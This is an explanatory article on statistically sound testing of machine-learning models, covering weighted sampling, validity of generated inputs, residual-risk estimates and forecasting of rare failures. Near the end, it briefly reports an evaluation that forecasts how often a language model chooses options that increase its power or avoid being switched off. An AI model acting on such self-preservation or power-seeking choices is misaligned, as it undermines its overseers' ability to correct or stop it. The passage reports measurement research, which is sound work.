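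Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling designs, including DeepEST and plain random sampling. One of the new designs picks each input with a probability πᵢ proportional to its warning signal and estimates the failure rate from n tests as

θ̂ = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ · (1/N) / πᵢ.

This is importance weighting with Q replaced by the pool's equal shares, 1/N, and G replaced by πᵢ. With 200 labels and confidence as the signal, this design found about 70 failures on the digit networks, compared with 15 for random sampling.

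Another design sorts the pool into ten groups by the warning signal, samples at random within each group and weights the results by group size. This is the same calculation as in the fog example, but with groups based on, for example, model confidence instead of weather. The design was among the three best estimators in 22 of the researchers' 24 comparisons.

DeepEST found the most failures in seven of nine combinations of dataset and warning signal, but its estimates were among the worst, even with its correction. The correction removes the bias, but the estimates can still vary widely between samples. Designs that focus most on finding failures therefore tend to need more labels to produce stable estimates. The researchers best balanced finding failures with estimating the failure rate by drawing tests in proportion to the warning signal, either directly or within random groups.

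When a model is confident in a wrong answer, the warning signal is weak, so the input is unlikely to be selected and receives a large weight if it is. If its selection probability πᵢ is a tenth of the average, one such failure among 200 tests adds 10/200, or five percentage points, to the estimated failure rate. In the DeepSample experiments, one design first picked a group and then an input within it, and its estimates jumped whenever such a failure was selected. Guerriero and colleagues point out that confidence is a good signal only if the network is well trained for the conditions in which it is used. A distribution shift can therefore make the estimates less stable even when the weights are correct.

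### Why DeepEST did badly in the larger comparison

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, DeepEST's estimates of classification accuracy were off by 22.68 points on average, while those from random choice were off by 1.97. How strongly this counts against DeepEST depends on how the study turned the test results into an estimate. Zhang and colleagues state that they calculate the estimated accuracy from the small selected set, and they do not mention DeepEST's correction.

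Zhang and colleagues appear to have left out DeepEST's correction. In the first MNIST setting, DeepEST found 38 mispredictions in an average of 125 tests, a raw failure share of 30.4%. The true failure rate was 5.14%, which is 25.3 points lower. The study reports an error of 25.57 points, almost the same as the uncorrected share would produce, and a small difference is expected because the reported error is averaged over four budgets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepEST did badly because it selects too many mispredicted inputs, but the correction is meant to offset exactly that. Their result is better read as the error a team would get by using DeepEST's tests without the weights.

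With the correction, DeepEST did much better in a small experiment in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023). The researchers swapped the labels of the digits 2 and 7 in the incoming data, which cut a classifier's accuracy from 86% to 70%. In three successive rounds, DeepEST estimated accuracies of 71.3%, 71.9% and 78.4%, and the true values were 70.0%, 72.6% and 78.1%. The test was easy because DeepEST had labels for 500 of the 1,000 inputs in each round and the figures are averages over five runs. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, scores methods both on the failures they find and on their estimates of the failure rate, which it corrects for unequal selection.

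### What the corrected estimate refers to

All these corrections estimate the failure rate of the pool, which may differ from the failure rate in use. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) states that uniform random sampling, the simplest case, gives an unbiased estimate if the pool itself came from the distribution that matters. To estimate the failure rate in use, the car maker could apply DeepEST to unlabelled images recorded on its customers' journeys. With old clear-weather images, it would get a good estimate of the old failure rate, and with generated images, it would learn only how often the detector fails on that pool.

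Research on active testing uses the same principle. A second model predicts which inputs are most worth labelling, and a correction called LURE adjusts for the unequal selection. *ProEval* (2026) gives the formula. If a team labels M inputs from a pool of N and picks the m-th with probability q, that input has the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1).

If every remaining input was equally likely to be chosen, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1, so the estimate is the ordinary average. Some methods lack such a correction. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes that AcTracer, a recent tool, selects tests in several stages but has no theoretical guarantee that its estimate is unbiased.

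A search can both find failures and estimate their frequency when its designers define the whole input space and the probability of each input. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this with school mathematics problems generated from a template. The method learns which variations a language model tends to get wrong, samples more of them, and then uses importance weighting to correct for the oversampling. For models with error rates between about 0.1% and 0.01%, the standard error was about 1% of the estimated rate. At an error rate of 0.01%, uniform random sampling would need about 100 million problems to be that precise. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, a difference that ordinary accuracy scores would hide. These rates apply to problems drawn uniformly from the template, but users will ask a different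 mix of questions.

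## Are the failures that generators find ones that could occur?

Weighting corrects for how often each kind of input occurs, but not for failures in the suite that aren't genuine. The model's answer may differ from the expected one because the model is wrong, or because the search produced an image that nobody could make sense of or turned a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

### Four properties of a generated input

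A **valid input** is one that belongs to the task. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Ordinary programs often check whether their inputs are valid. For example, a square-root function can raise an error for a negative number. But an image classifier accepts any grid of pixels of the right size, so an animal classifier will label even a photograph of a car as an animal.

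A realistic input looks like something a real camera, customer or writer could have produced. An input can be valid without being realistic. For example, a heavily retouched picture of a dog may look nothing like a photograph but still clearly show a dog.

An input is correctly labelled if the oracle's expected answer is right. If added fog hides the pedestrian, a person looking at the picture would answer "no pedestrian", and a detector that gives the same answer has read the picture correctly. (Someone is still on the road, so the maker may want the car to slow down in such fog, but retraining the detector on that picture won't help.)

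Finally, an input is likely in use if its kind is common in the operating profile. If the car maker sells only in Singapore, customers will practically never meet a pedestrian in a snowstorm. A failure on a generated picture of that scene therefore adds almost nothing to the failure rate in use, even if the picture is valid, realistic and correctly labelled. If the maker starts selling in Norway, such scenes become common.

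Wrong labels also distort the weighted estimates. In the fog suite, the detector failed on 360 of 900 foggy images, or 40%. If the fog had hidden the pedestrian completely in 90 of those 360, the true failure rate in fog would be 30%. Correcting the labels would lower the overall estimate only from 1.39% to 1.29%. But a maker who used the uncorrected rate to decide whether to allow driving in fog would have overstated the risk there by a third.

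### What people saw in the failing images

Riccio and Tonella checked the output of five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws digits from curves. Each tool produced 100 images of a handwritten 5 (MNIST) that the classifier got wrong, and another 100 of a 5 from house numbers cropped from street photographs (SVHN). For everyday photographs (ImageNet), each tool except DeepJanus produced 20 images of pizza. The researchers found no suitable way to model photographs for DeepJanus.

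The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site and showed each image to two of them. Each person chose a label or answered that the image did not belong to the task. They then dropped the images on which the two people disagreed about validity. The table gives the results in per cent, along with those of two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle.

| Task | Generator | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People called valid | Valid images that kept their label |
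|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 81 | 92 |
| | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 100 | 99 |
| | Sinvad | 97 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 99 | 54 |
| | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 77 | 79 |
| | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 96 | 50 |
| | Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 81 | 46 |
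| | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| | Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 60 | 83 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

(The paper is inconsistent about SelfOracle's verdict on DLFuzz's digits. It gives 85% here, but its comparison with human judgement has SelfOracle accepting every image.)

People judged most of the images valid. Changed labels were a bigger problem, especially for house numbers, where on average only 38% of the valid images kept their original label. In the most extreme case, Sinvad reported 100 failures. The two assessors agreed on the validity of 74 and judged 67 of them valid, but only about six of those 67 still showed a 5. The search had turned many of the others into a different digit, which the classifier may well have read correctly.

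DLFuzz scores best on validity because its changes are almost invisible, but Riccio and Tonella point out that such pixel noise rarely occurs in practice unless a camera malfunctions. They consider tools that generate this noise more relevant to security testing, where an attacker may add it on purpose. A team that chooses the generator with the best validity could therefore end up with failures that its customers would hardly ever see.

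The study used only one starting class per task. Its surveys contained generated images and an attention check, so they don't measure how often people would misread the original street photographs, which are small and blurry. Some of the lost labels on house numbers may be due to the quality of those photographs. Still, there is reason to expect more invalid failures as models improve. In earlier work on DeepJanus, the same two researchers found that failing images were more likely to be invalid when the model under test was good, possibly because the generator has to move further from the seed before a good model makes a mistake.

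### How an automated validator works

Paying people to look at every generated image soon becomes expensive. DAIV and SelfOracle try to replace them with a variational autoencoder, the kind of model that Sinvad uses to make images. They work in four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the same images that trained the classifier, so that it learns to rebuild such images accurately.
2. Measure the reconstruction error on known images. If x̂ is the rebuilt version of image x, the error e(x) is the size of the difference between x and x̂.
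3. Choose a threshold τ. SelfOracle fits a statistical distribution to the errors on the training images and sets τ so that only a chosen share of such images would exceed it (0.01% in this study).
4. Run each generated image through the autoencoder and reject it if e(x) > τ.

DAIV differs in two ways. Its score also accounts for how uncertain the autoencoder is about each pixel, and it needs a set of known outsiders, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier. It picks the threshold that best separates the outsiders from ordinary images. Both methods rely on the autoencoder being worse at rebuilding images unlike those it was trained on.

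On average, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. They performed worse than these figures suggest. The 84% includes ImageNet, where they rejected nothing, and the average for the two tasks involving digits is about 76%. People called so many images valid that accepting every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time.

Of the 95 images that both assessors called invalid, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle rejected 29. SelfOracle's 29 were all house numbers generated by DeepJanus, but it rejected 75 of the 76 images in that set on which the assessors agreed, including 46 valid ones. For DeepXplore's handwritten digits, DAIV and SelfOracle each accepted all 18 invalid images and rejected at least 60 of the 75 valid ones. DeepXplore's lighting changes had left some images almost completely white or black, and nearly blank images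 may be easy for the validators to reconstruct.

Neither validator checks labels. If the search turns a 5 into a convincing 6, the image resembles the training data and passes.

### The dilemma under distribution shift

This kind of validator measures how closely an image resembles the training data, but a team that expects a shift needs tests that differ from the training data. Suppose the car maker trains both its detector and the autoencoder on the same clear-weather photographs. Foggy images may then have a large reconstruction error, and the filter will reject the conditions the maker wants to test. Raising the threshold lets the foggy images through, but it also admits more of the nonsensical images that the filter was meant to remove.

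Riccio and Tonella did not test a change in operating conditions, but two of their results show how this can happen. MNIST digits have a completely black background, and when DLFuzz added noise to it that people hardly noticed, DAIV rejected 63% of the images. DeepJanus drew its house numbers in black and white, but the training photographs were in colour, so the validators rejected nearly all of the drawn numbers even though people could read most of them. On ImageNet, invalid images could pass validation because the training photographs are so varied that the autoencoder had learned to rebuild almost any texture. This included Sinvad's incoherent patchworks, which people did not recognise as real objects.

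The researchers suggest training validators on slightly noisy images as well and adding information from people about what an image means. An autoencoder needs no labels, so the car maker could also train it on photographs from foggy roads. This would help only with conditions the maker has foreseen and photographed. For other conditions, people could check a random sample of the rejected images to see whether the filter is discarding useful tests.

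### Diffusion models and quality scores

Newer generators make more convincing pictures, but the label can still change. Maryam and colleagues had 364 people judge failing images from their search, with two people per image. With a diffusion model and the larger of two step sizes, the search produced 73 failing pizza images, and the assessors judged all 73 valid and still saw pizza in 63. The same settings produced 95 failing house-number images, of which 22 were valid and only four kept their label. The smaller step produced only 66 failing house-number images, but 15 were valid and kept their label, so a team that compared the step sizes by counting failures would have chosen the worse one.

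HyNeA, the diffusion tool from 2026, did better in a human study by Weissl and colleagues. Raters gave its ImageNet pictures an average realism of 0.75 out of 1, and 79% of their judgements confirmed the intended class. GIFTbench, an older diffusion tool, scored 0.44 and 46%, and Mimicry, which uses a generative adversarial network, scored 0.39 and 29%. The study had only 20 usable responses, the raters agreed only moderately, and GIFTbench's scores came from four images. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large enough to take seriously, but about a fifth of the judgements did not confirm the intended class even for HyNeA.

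A broken generator can also produce a high failure count. When Mzoughi and colleagues ran Sinvad on ImageNet in 2025, it was counted as succeeding on 100% of the seeds, although some of its images were plain black. Across the tools they tested, those that found more failures tended to produce less natural images. AdvGAN, which uses a generative adversarial network, was one of the exceptions. It made the classifier fail on 99% of the handwritten digits and had the best naturalness score on that dataset. The score, LPIPS, measures how different an image looks from its seed, so a realistic image that looks unlike its seed also scores badly.

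Other scores compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Two common ones are FID and KID, where lower values mean the sets are more alike. Weissl and colleagues varied HyNeA's settings and found that FID tracked human ratings of realism, with a rank correlation of 0.82. They then used FID in place of human raters on two other datasets.

Arif and colleagues were more cautious about using KID to exclude implausible combinations of perturbations from TestifAI. On one task, images with scores up to about 0.06 generally looked valid. But some images that a person could identify had the same scores as images that nobody could, and some images with worse scores were easier to recognise than some with better scores. They conclude that choosing a cut-off requires knowledge of the domain. For their text task they used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an altered sentence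 with that of the original and also needs a cut-off.

The two findings are compatible because FID can show which settings of a tool produce more realistic images on average, while filtering requires judging each test individually. FID and KID also measure distance from existing data, so they have the same problem as the validators when the data shifts. For example, genuine photographs of fog would score badly against a collection taken in clear weather.

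### Spurious failures and rules that describe them

A team can look for the conditions under which tests fail instead of judging each test separately. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) defines a **spurious failure** as one that occurs because the test breaks an assumption about the system's environment. One system in the paper is an aircraft autopilot that should reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. Any autopilot will fail if the test points the aircraft's nose down and leaves the engine with almost no power. Another system is a router program that gives video calls priority over other traffic. With enough traffic, call quality will collapse under any design.

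Often nobody has written all these assumptions down, so the researchers infer them from test results. They first run a batch of varied tests and score how clearly each passes or fails. Running the real system is slow, so they train several fast approximations of it and use whichever is currently most accurate to predict the results of further tests. When a prediction is too uncertain to show whether a test passes, they run the real system and use the result to improve the approximations. A learning algorithm then turns all the results into IF–THEN rules. The researchers keep the rules whose matching tests all failed, and a person decides whether each describes a spurious failure or a real fault.

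An engineer with more than 25 years' experience confirmed that all seven rules obtained for the router described overload. Six were close to limits he already knew. Under the seventh, quality fails when three classes of traffic together use more than 75% of their combined maximum. He said he could not have worked this out from his existing tests, and the source code confirmed that those three classes had priority over the others.

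The researchers obtained 56 rules for the autopilot. Using the aircraft's handbook, they found that 47 described spurious failures, but they could not tell whether the other nine came from real faults or from further unstated assumptions. They could not have obtained any of the 47 from the initial batch of tests alone.

The rules also help with the problem of counting failures that share a cause. The new method found 2.3 times as many failures as the alternatives, but its predictions about which tests would fail were only 2% to 14% more accurate. Jodat and colleagues regard the gain in accuracy as the fairer measure of progress.

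Neither system is a trained model, and the researchers leave computer vision to future work. But both systems take named numbers as inputs, as a loan model does. A rule for a loan model might show that a group of failures all involve applicants aged 19 with 30 years in the same job, and a loan officer would see at once that no such applicant exists. A rule for the pedestrian detector would have to use quantities such as fog density and blur. A generator can record these when it adds them, but a search through a latent space does not provide them. If the detector fails whenever visibility drops below 20 metres, someone still has to check whether a human driver could see the pedestrian.

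A spurious failure may still call for action. A pilot can point the nose down by mistake and a faulty sensor can send impossible values, so Jodat and colleagues recommend safeguards against invalid inputs. For the autopilot, the safeguard could be a check that warns the pilot when the throttle is too low to climb, without changing the autopilot's control rules.

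## What does it show when testing finds no more failures?

A search may eventually run for days without finding a new failure. How reassuring this is depends on how the team chose the tests. A run with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate in use if the tests were representative, but not if they came from a guided search.

### A clean representative sample

Suppose the car maker draws n images at random from its customers' driving, labels them, and finds that the detector gets every one right. If the failure rate in use is θ, the chance of this result is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of θ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

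(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ when θ is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996.

After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is therefore about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. The maker would need three million clean tests to lower the limit to one failure in a million uses. A single failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%. The limit means that a detector with a failure rate above 0.1% would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time, not that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%.

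The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 images come from 30 journeys, with 100 similar frames from each, the detector may get all the frames from a journey right or all of them wrong. The maker then has only 30 independent tests, and the limit is nearly 10%. The limit also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If the people labelling the images miss half the failures, the limit doubles.

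The calculation does not hold for a guided search. The tests do not come from the operating profile, so their chance of failing is not θ, and the result of one test influences the choice of the next. The calculated limit on the failure rate can therefore be too high or too low. If the search concentrates on images that are hard for the detector, 3,000 tests without a failure may mean that the detector is much better than the formula suggests. But suppose, as before, that 1% of driving takes place in snow and the detector fails on half the snowy images. The failure rate in use is then at least 0.5%, five times the calculated limit, and a search that never produces snow will find none of these failures.

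### The chance of discovering something new

**Residual risk** is the probability of failures that testing has not yet revealed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) measures it as the chance that a fuzzer's next input exposes such a failure. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can say with any confidence that none exists. The 3/n limit is consistent with this, since it shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. Böhme proposes estimating how likely further testing is to find something new.

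The method comes from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest catches some species many times, others once, and many not at all. The ecologist can use the catch to estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to a species not yet caught. In testing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species could be, for example, the path it takes through the program's code.

The standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

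U = f₁ / n,

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why it works, treat each of the n tests in turn as if it had come last. It would have been a discovery only if no other test was of the same kind, and this is true of exactly f₁ tests. So f₁/n is the share of tests that would have revealed something new.

Turing and Good developed the method while breaking German naval messages in the Second World War. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates a simplified version of their problem, in which each message uses one of 17,576 three-letter keys and some keys are more common than others. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new key was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new key.

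A related formula estimates how many kinds exist in total. If S kinds have appeared so far, f₁ of them exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimate is S + f₁²/(2f₂). In one of the book's experiments, 200,000 random inputs to a web-page parser produced 66 different execution traces (sets of executed statements), and the formula gave an estimate of about 73 in total. After another 200,000 inputs, the count had reached 72. A team can use this estimate to decide whether to keep searching.

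The discovery probability is also an upper limit on the residual risk. If no test has failed so far, and each kind of input is split into inputs that fail and inputs that don't, then all the failing kinds are still undiscovered. The chance of finding a new kind is therefore at least as large as the chance of finding a failure.

This argument applies to the true discovery probability, but f₁/n is only an estimate of it. If a team classes all its inputs as one kind, f₁ and the estimate both fall to zero after two clean tests, whatever the failure rate. If the kinds are broad, the estimate can reach zero long before the team has much evidence. Unlike the 3/n limit, f₁/n on its own does not allow for chance.

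Narrow kinds cause the opposite problem, because a single input to an ordinary program runs many pieces of code. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which four pieces of code have run exactly once after 99 tests, so the estimate is about 0.04. The hundredth test enters a rarely used part of the program and raises the number of pieces run exactly once to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They solve this by counting the tests that run at least one of these pieces. The example has three such tests, so the estimate is 0.03.

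The researchers compared the two estimates on eight widely used programs, using a fuzzer that generated inputs without guidance. For the median program, the new estimate's error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. For the database program SQLite, the discovery probability fell to one in a thousand after about 6 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7 minutes and the Good–Turing estimate after 356, so a team waiting for the Good–Turing estimate would have tested for almost six hours longer than necessary.

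Even the new estimate was far above the actual chance of finding a bug. On four programs with known bugs, its error was 39 to 348 times the true risk, because most new code contains no bug. Such an estimate is safe as an upper limit, but a team relying on it may keep testing long after the real risk is small.

### When a search changes its own odds

Good–Turing assumes that the probability of each kind stays the same throughout testing. In the search-loop example, the generator kept a foggy image because fog had lowered the detector's score, then added the blur that caused a failure. Suppose two random alterations have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing this combination. Once the generator has kept the foggy image, it needs only the blur, so the chance might rise to 1 in 100. An estimate based on the earlier tests would be much too low.

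This effect is called **adaptive bias**. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for unguided fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk that remains in a guided search. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk reaches the allowed level may need to run the search orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk reaches it. This result is more worrying than that of Böhme's preliminary 2018 study, in which the estimates for a guided fuzzer had fairly low bias that shrank as testing continued.

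The 2021 paper also proposed two kinds of corrected estimate, which Lee and Böhme later tested on guided searches of the same eight programs. Reset counts rare discoveries only since the search last added a seed. It was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average. Mean Local makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by how often the search uses that seed. It was too high by a factor of about 70 on average, or about 33 when it also allowed for discoveries that occur together. An estimate that is too low can lead a team to stop while there is still much to find, and one that is too high wastes testing time.

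Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that adaptive bias can make an estimate too high or too low. They divide a guided search into stretches short enough that the probabilities hardly change, shuffle the tests within each stretch, and extrapolate from the resulting estimates. For four of five programs, their forecasts had at most a tenth of the error of a standard method from ecology. But these forecasts are of how much new code the search will reach, which is less directly related to the chance of a failure.

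All these experiments used ordinary programs. A neural network runs nearly the same code for every input, so a team testing one would have to define the kinds differently, for example by weather and lighting. The results would then depend on how finely the team divided the kinds.

### The generator's next test and the user's next input

Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would apply only to the generator's next test. If the discovery probability has fallen to one in a million, the car maker will probably find little by running the same search for another day. But the next image from a customer's camera may still show snow, which the generator cannot produce. Conversely, a search may keep finding new failures in combinations of fog, glare and blur that customers almost never encounter, so the residual risk stays high even though the model rarely fails in use.

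Good–Turing is more relevant to the release decision when the maker applies it to real inputs. Suppose the maker draws 20,000 images independently from customers' driving and sorts each into one group by weather, lighting and type of road. If 40 groups contain exactly one image, about 40/20,000, or 0.2%, of driving takes place in combinations of conditions missing from the sample. This figure doesn't measure how well the detector works in those conditions, and it holds only while customers' driving stays the same.

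### Neuron coverage as a stopping rule

Some teams stop a search when it reaches a target for neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test has activated. Guo and colleagues describe a typical coverage-guided search as continuing until it reaches a set level of coverage or runs out of resources. Coverage is attractive as a stopping rule because it has a clear maximum, and a team can count the neurons that no test has activated even though it can't know how many failures remain.

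A model can have any failure rate even when its tests reach full neuron coverage. Coverage doesn't measure whether the model's outputs are correct, and a neuron counts as covered after a single activation. Clear-weather images might activate every neuron in the pedestrian detector, in which case adding fog could not raise the coverage, even if the detector failed on every foggy image. Coverage also depends on the activation threshold, so lowering the threshold can raise the coverage of the same tests without providing any new evidence about the model.

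The selection study by Zhang and colleagues also gives little support for stopping testing at a coverage target. In that study, a network that was wrong about half the time looked nearly perfect on tests chosen for neuron coverage.

Defenders of coverage can reply that it still widens the search and helps it find more than one weakness. Other coverage criteria measure how thoroughly tests cover the range of inputs and outputs, so an objection to counting active neurons does not apply equally to every form of coverage.

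These are good reasons to use coverage as a guide and to treat low coverage as a warning. If a fifth of the neurons have never been active, the tests have probably missed some of the model's behaviour. But these reasons do not show that high coverage means few remaining failures, so a team that uses a coverage target to decide when a model is ready for release is relying on an unproven assumption.

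### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A company that tests a language model on 1,000 representative queries and sees no dangerous answers can conclude only that the rate is no more than about 0.3%. At that rate, a billion queries would produce three million dangerous answers. Replaying recorded conversations can miss rare failures in the same way. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this problem by getting more information from each query.

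A language model can answer the same query differently each time, perhaps refusing 9,999 times and giving a dangerous answer once. The researchers call the chance of the unwanted behaviour the query's **elicitation probability**, p(x). It measures how likely the behaviour is, even when a single answer doesn't show it. They calculate p(x) from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular answer, or estimate it by sampling many answers.

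In a larger set of queries, the highest elicitation probability will usually be higher. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches, so that the chance of p(x) ≥ Q(n) is 1/n. The researchers found that Q(n) tends to follow a power law:

−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides −ln Q(n) by the same amount. In the invented example below, it falls by a quarter each time.

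| Queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n), the forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

A team that sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. By measuring how likely each of those queries is to produce the behaviour, the team could forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce it about once in every 850 attempts.

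To fit the curve, the researchers convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n, with k = −1/a. The idea comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value follows one of three standard patterns as the sample grows. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives this straight line. The researchers assume that elicitation probabilities follow the Gumbel pattern, and they support this assumption mainly with their experiments.

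In the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the two base models behind them.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in a more favourable case, forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The typical error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 20. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened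 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each receives one answer:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)).

The chance of at least one bad answer can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

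Another experiment used 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a business might give a sales or medical assistant. The researchers forecast how likely the model would be to choose options that increased its power or kept it from being switched off. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most for a release decision, where the probability had not exceeded one half in any test so far. The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers caution that a model may behave differently when it can respond freely.

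These forecasts depend on more assumptions than the 3/n limit does. Each uses only ten test queries, so an unusual test set can distort it, and even 1,000 queries may be too few to show how the most extreme ones behave. The experiments covered increases of up to about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. The forecasts for dangerous information also generally became less accurate as the number of queries grew. Jones and colleagues still expect the method to work for billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

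The forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives after release. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, and they suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release. But people trying to misuse a model learn from its refusals and change their approach, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it becomes more capable. In either case, the riskiest queries after release may be of a kind missing from the test set, and extending the old curve would not reveal them.

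## Can generated tests predict performance on changed data?

Generated tests can support a conditional forecast, such as "if fog rises to 10% of use, the detector will fail on 4.9% of images". This forecast doesn't include how likely the change is or whether other things will change too. Someone deciding whether to release the model would rather know next year's failure rate, but estimating it requires further evidence or assumptions.

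### Conditional forecasts

The fog forecast uses the same invented failure rates as before, 40% in fog and 1% in clear weather. If fog makes up a share q of use, the failure rate is

θ(q) = q × 0.40 + (1 − q) × 0.01,

and at q = 0.10 this comes to 0.040 + 0.009 = 0.049, or 4.9%. Each extra percentage point of fog adds 0.39 points to the failure rate, so a maker that tolerates a failure rate of 3% can accept about 5% fog. The maker can use this to set operating limits without knowing how much fog there will be.

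The forecast assumes that the failure rates within fog and within clear weather stay the same. Suppose the maker also switches to a new camera, and the slightly different colours raise failures in clear weather from 1% to 5%. The failure rate becomes

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.085, or 8.5%.

Reweighting the old tests would not reveal this problem, because all the clear images in the suite come from the old camera, and the detector fails on 1% of them whatever their weight. Assuming that 19% of images are foggy would also give an overall failure rate of 8.5% at the old rates, but the maker would have no reason to choose 19%. A generator could expose the problem only if someone knew enough about the new camera to imitate its pictures.

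To turn a conditional forecast into a prediction, the maker therefore needs to know the future mix of conditions, perhaps from weather records and sales plans. It also needs evidence that the failure rate within each condition will stay the same.

### Two futures with the same inputs

The maker could see that the new camera's images look different, but sometimes a model's error rate changes while its inputs look the same. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 200 of 1,000 applicants will default. If the economy is steady, 120 of those 200 would default, as would 40 of the other 800, so the model is wrong about 80 + 40 people, or 12%. If there is a recession, 160 of the 200 and 160 of the other 800 would default, so the model is wrong about 40 + 160 people, or 20%.

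The 1,000 applications, the model's predictions and its confidence in them are the same in both futures. Any test whose expected answers come from old labels, or from a rule such as "a higher income should not raise the predicted risk", therefore gives the same result in both. A method that estimates a single failure rate from these results must be wrong in at least one future. To tell the futures apart, the lender needs new labels or an assumption that rules one out.

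Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They suppose that a team perfectly knows both the old distribution of inputs and answers and the new distribution of inputs. If the team assumes nothing about the classifier, it can determine the classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible relation between the new inputs and their right answers. The researchers conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

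According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), collecting more unlabelled inputs gives a more precise picture of the new input distribution but can't show which compatible labelling produced the data. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a case in which no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data shows which of two measurements a classifier should rely on.

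Similar results appeared earlier in research on domain adaptation, which tries to make a model trained on one kind of data work on another. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that two tasks can look the same in the available data even though reweighting the old examples greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

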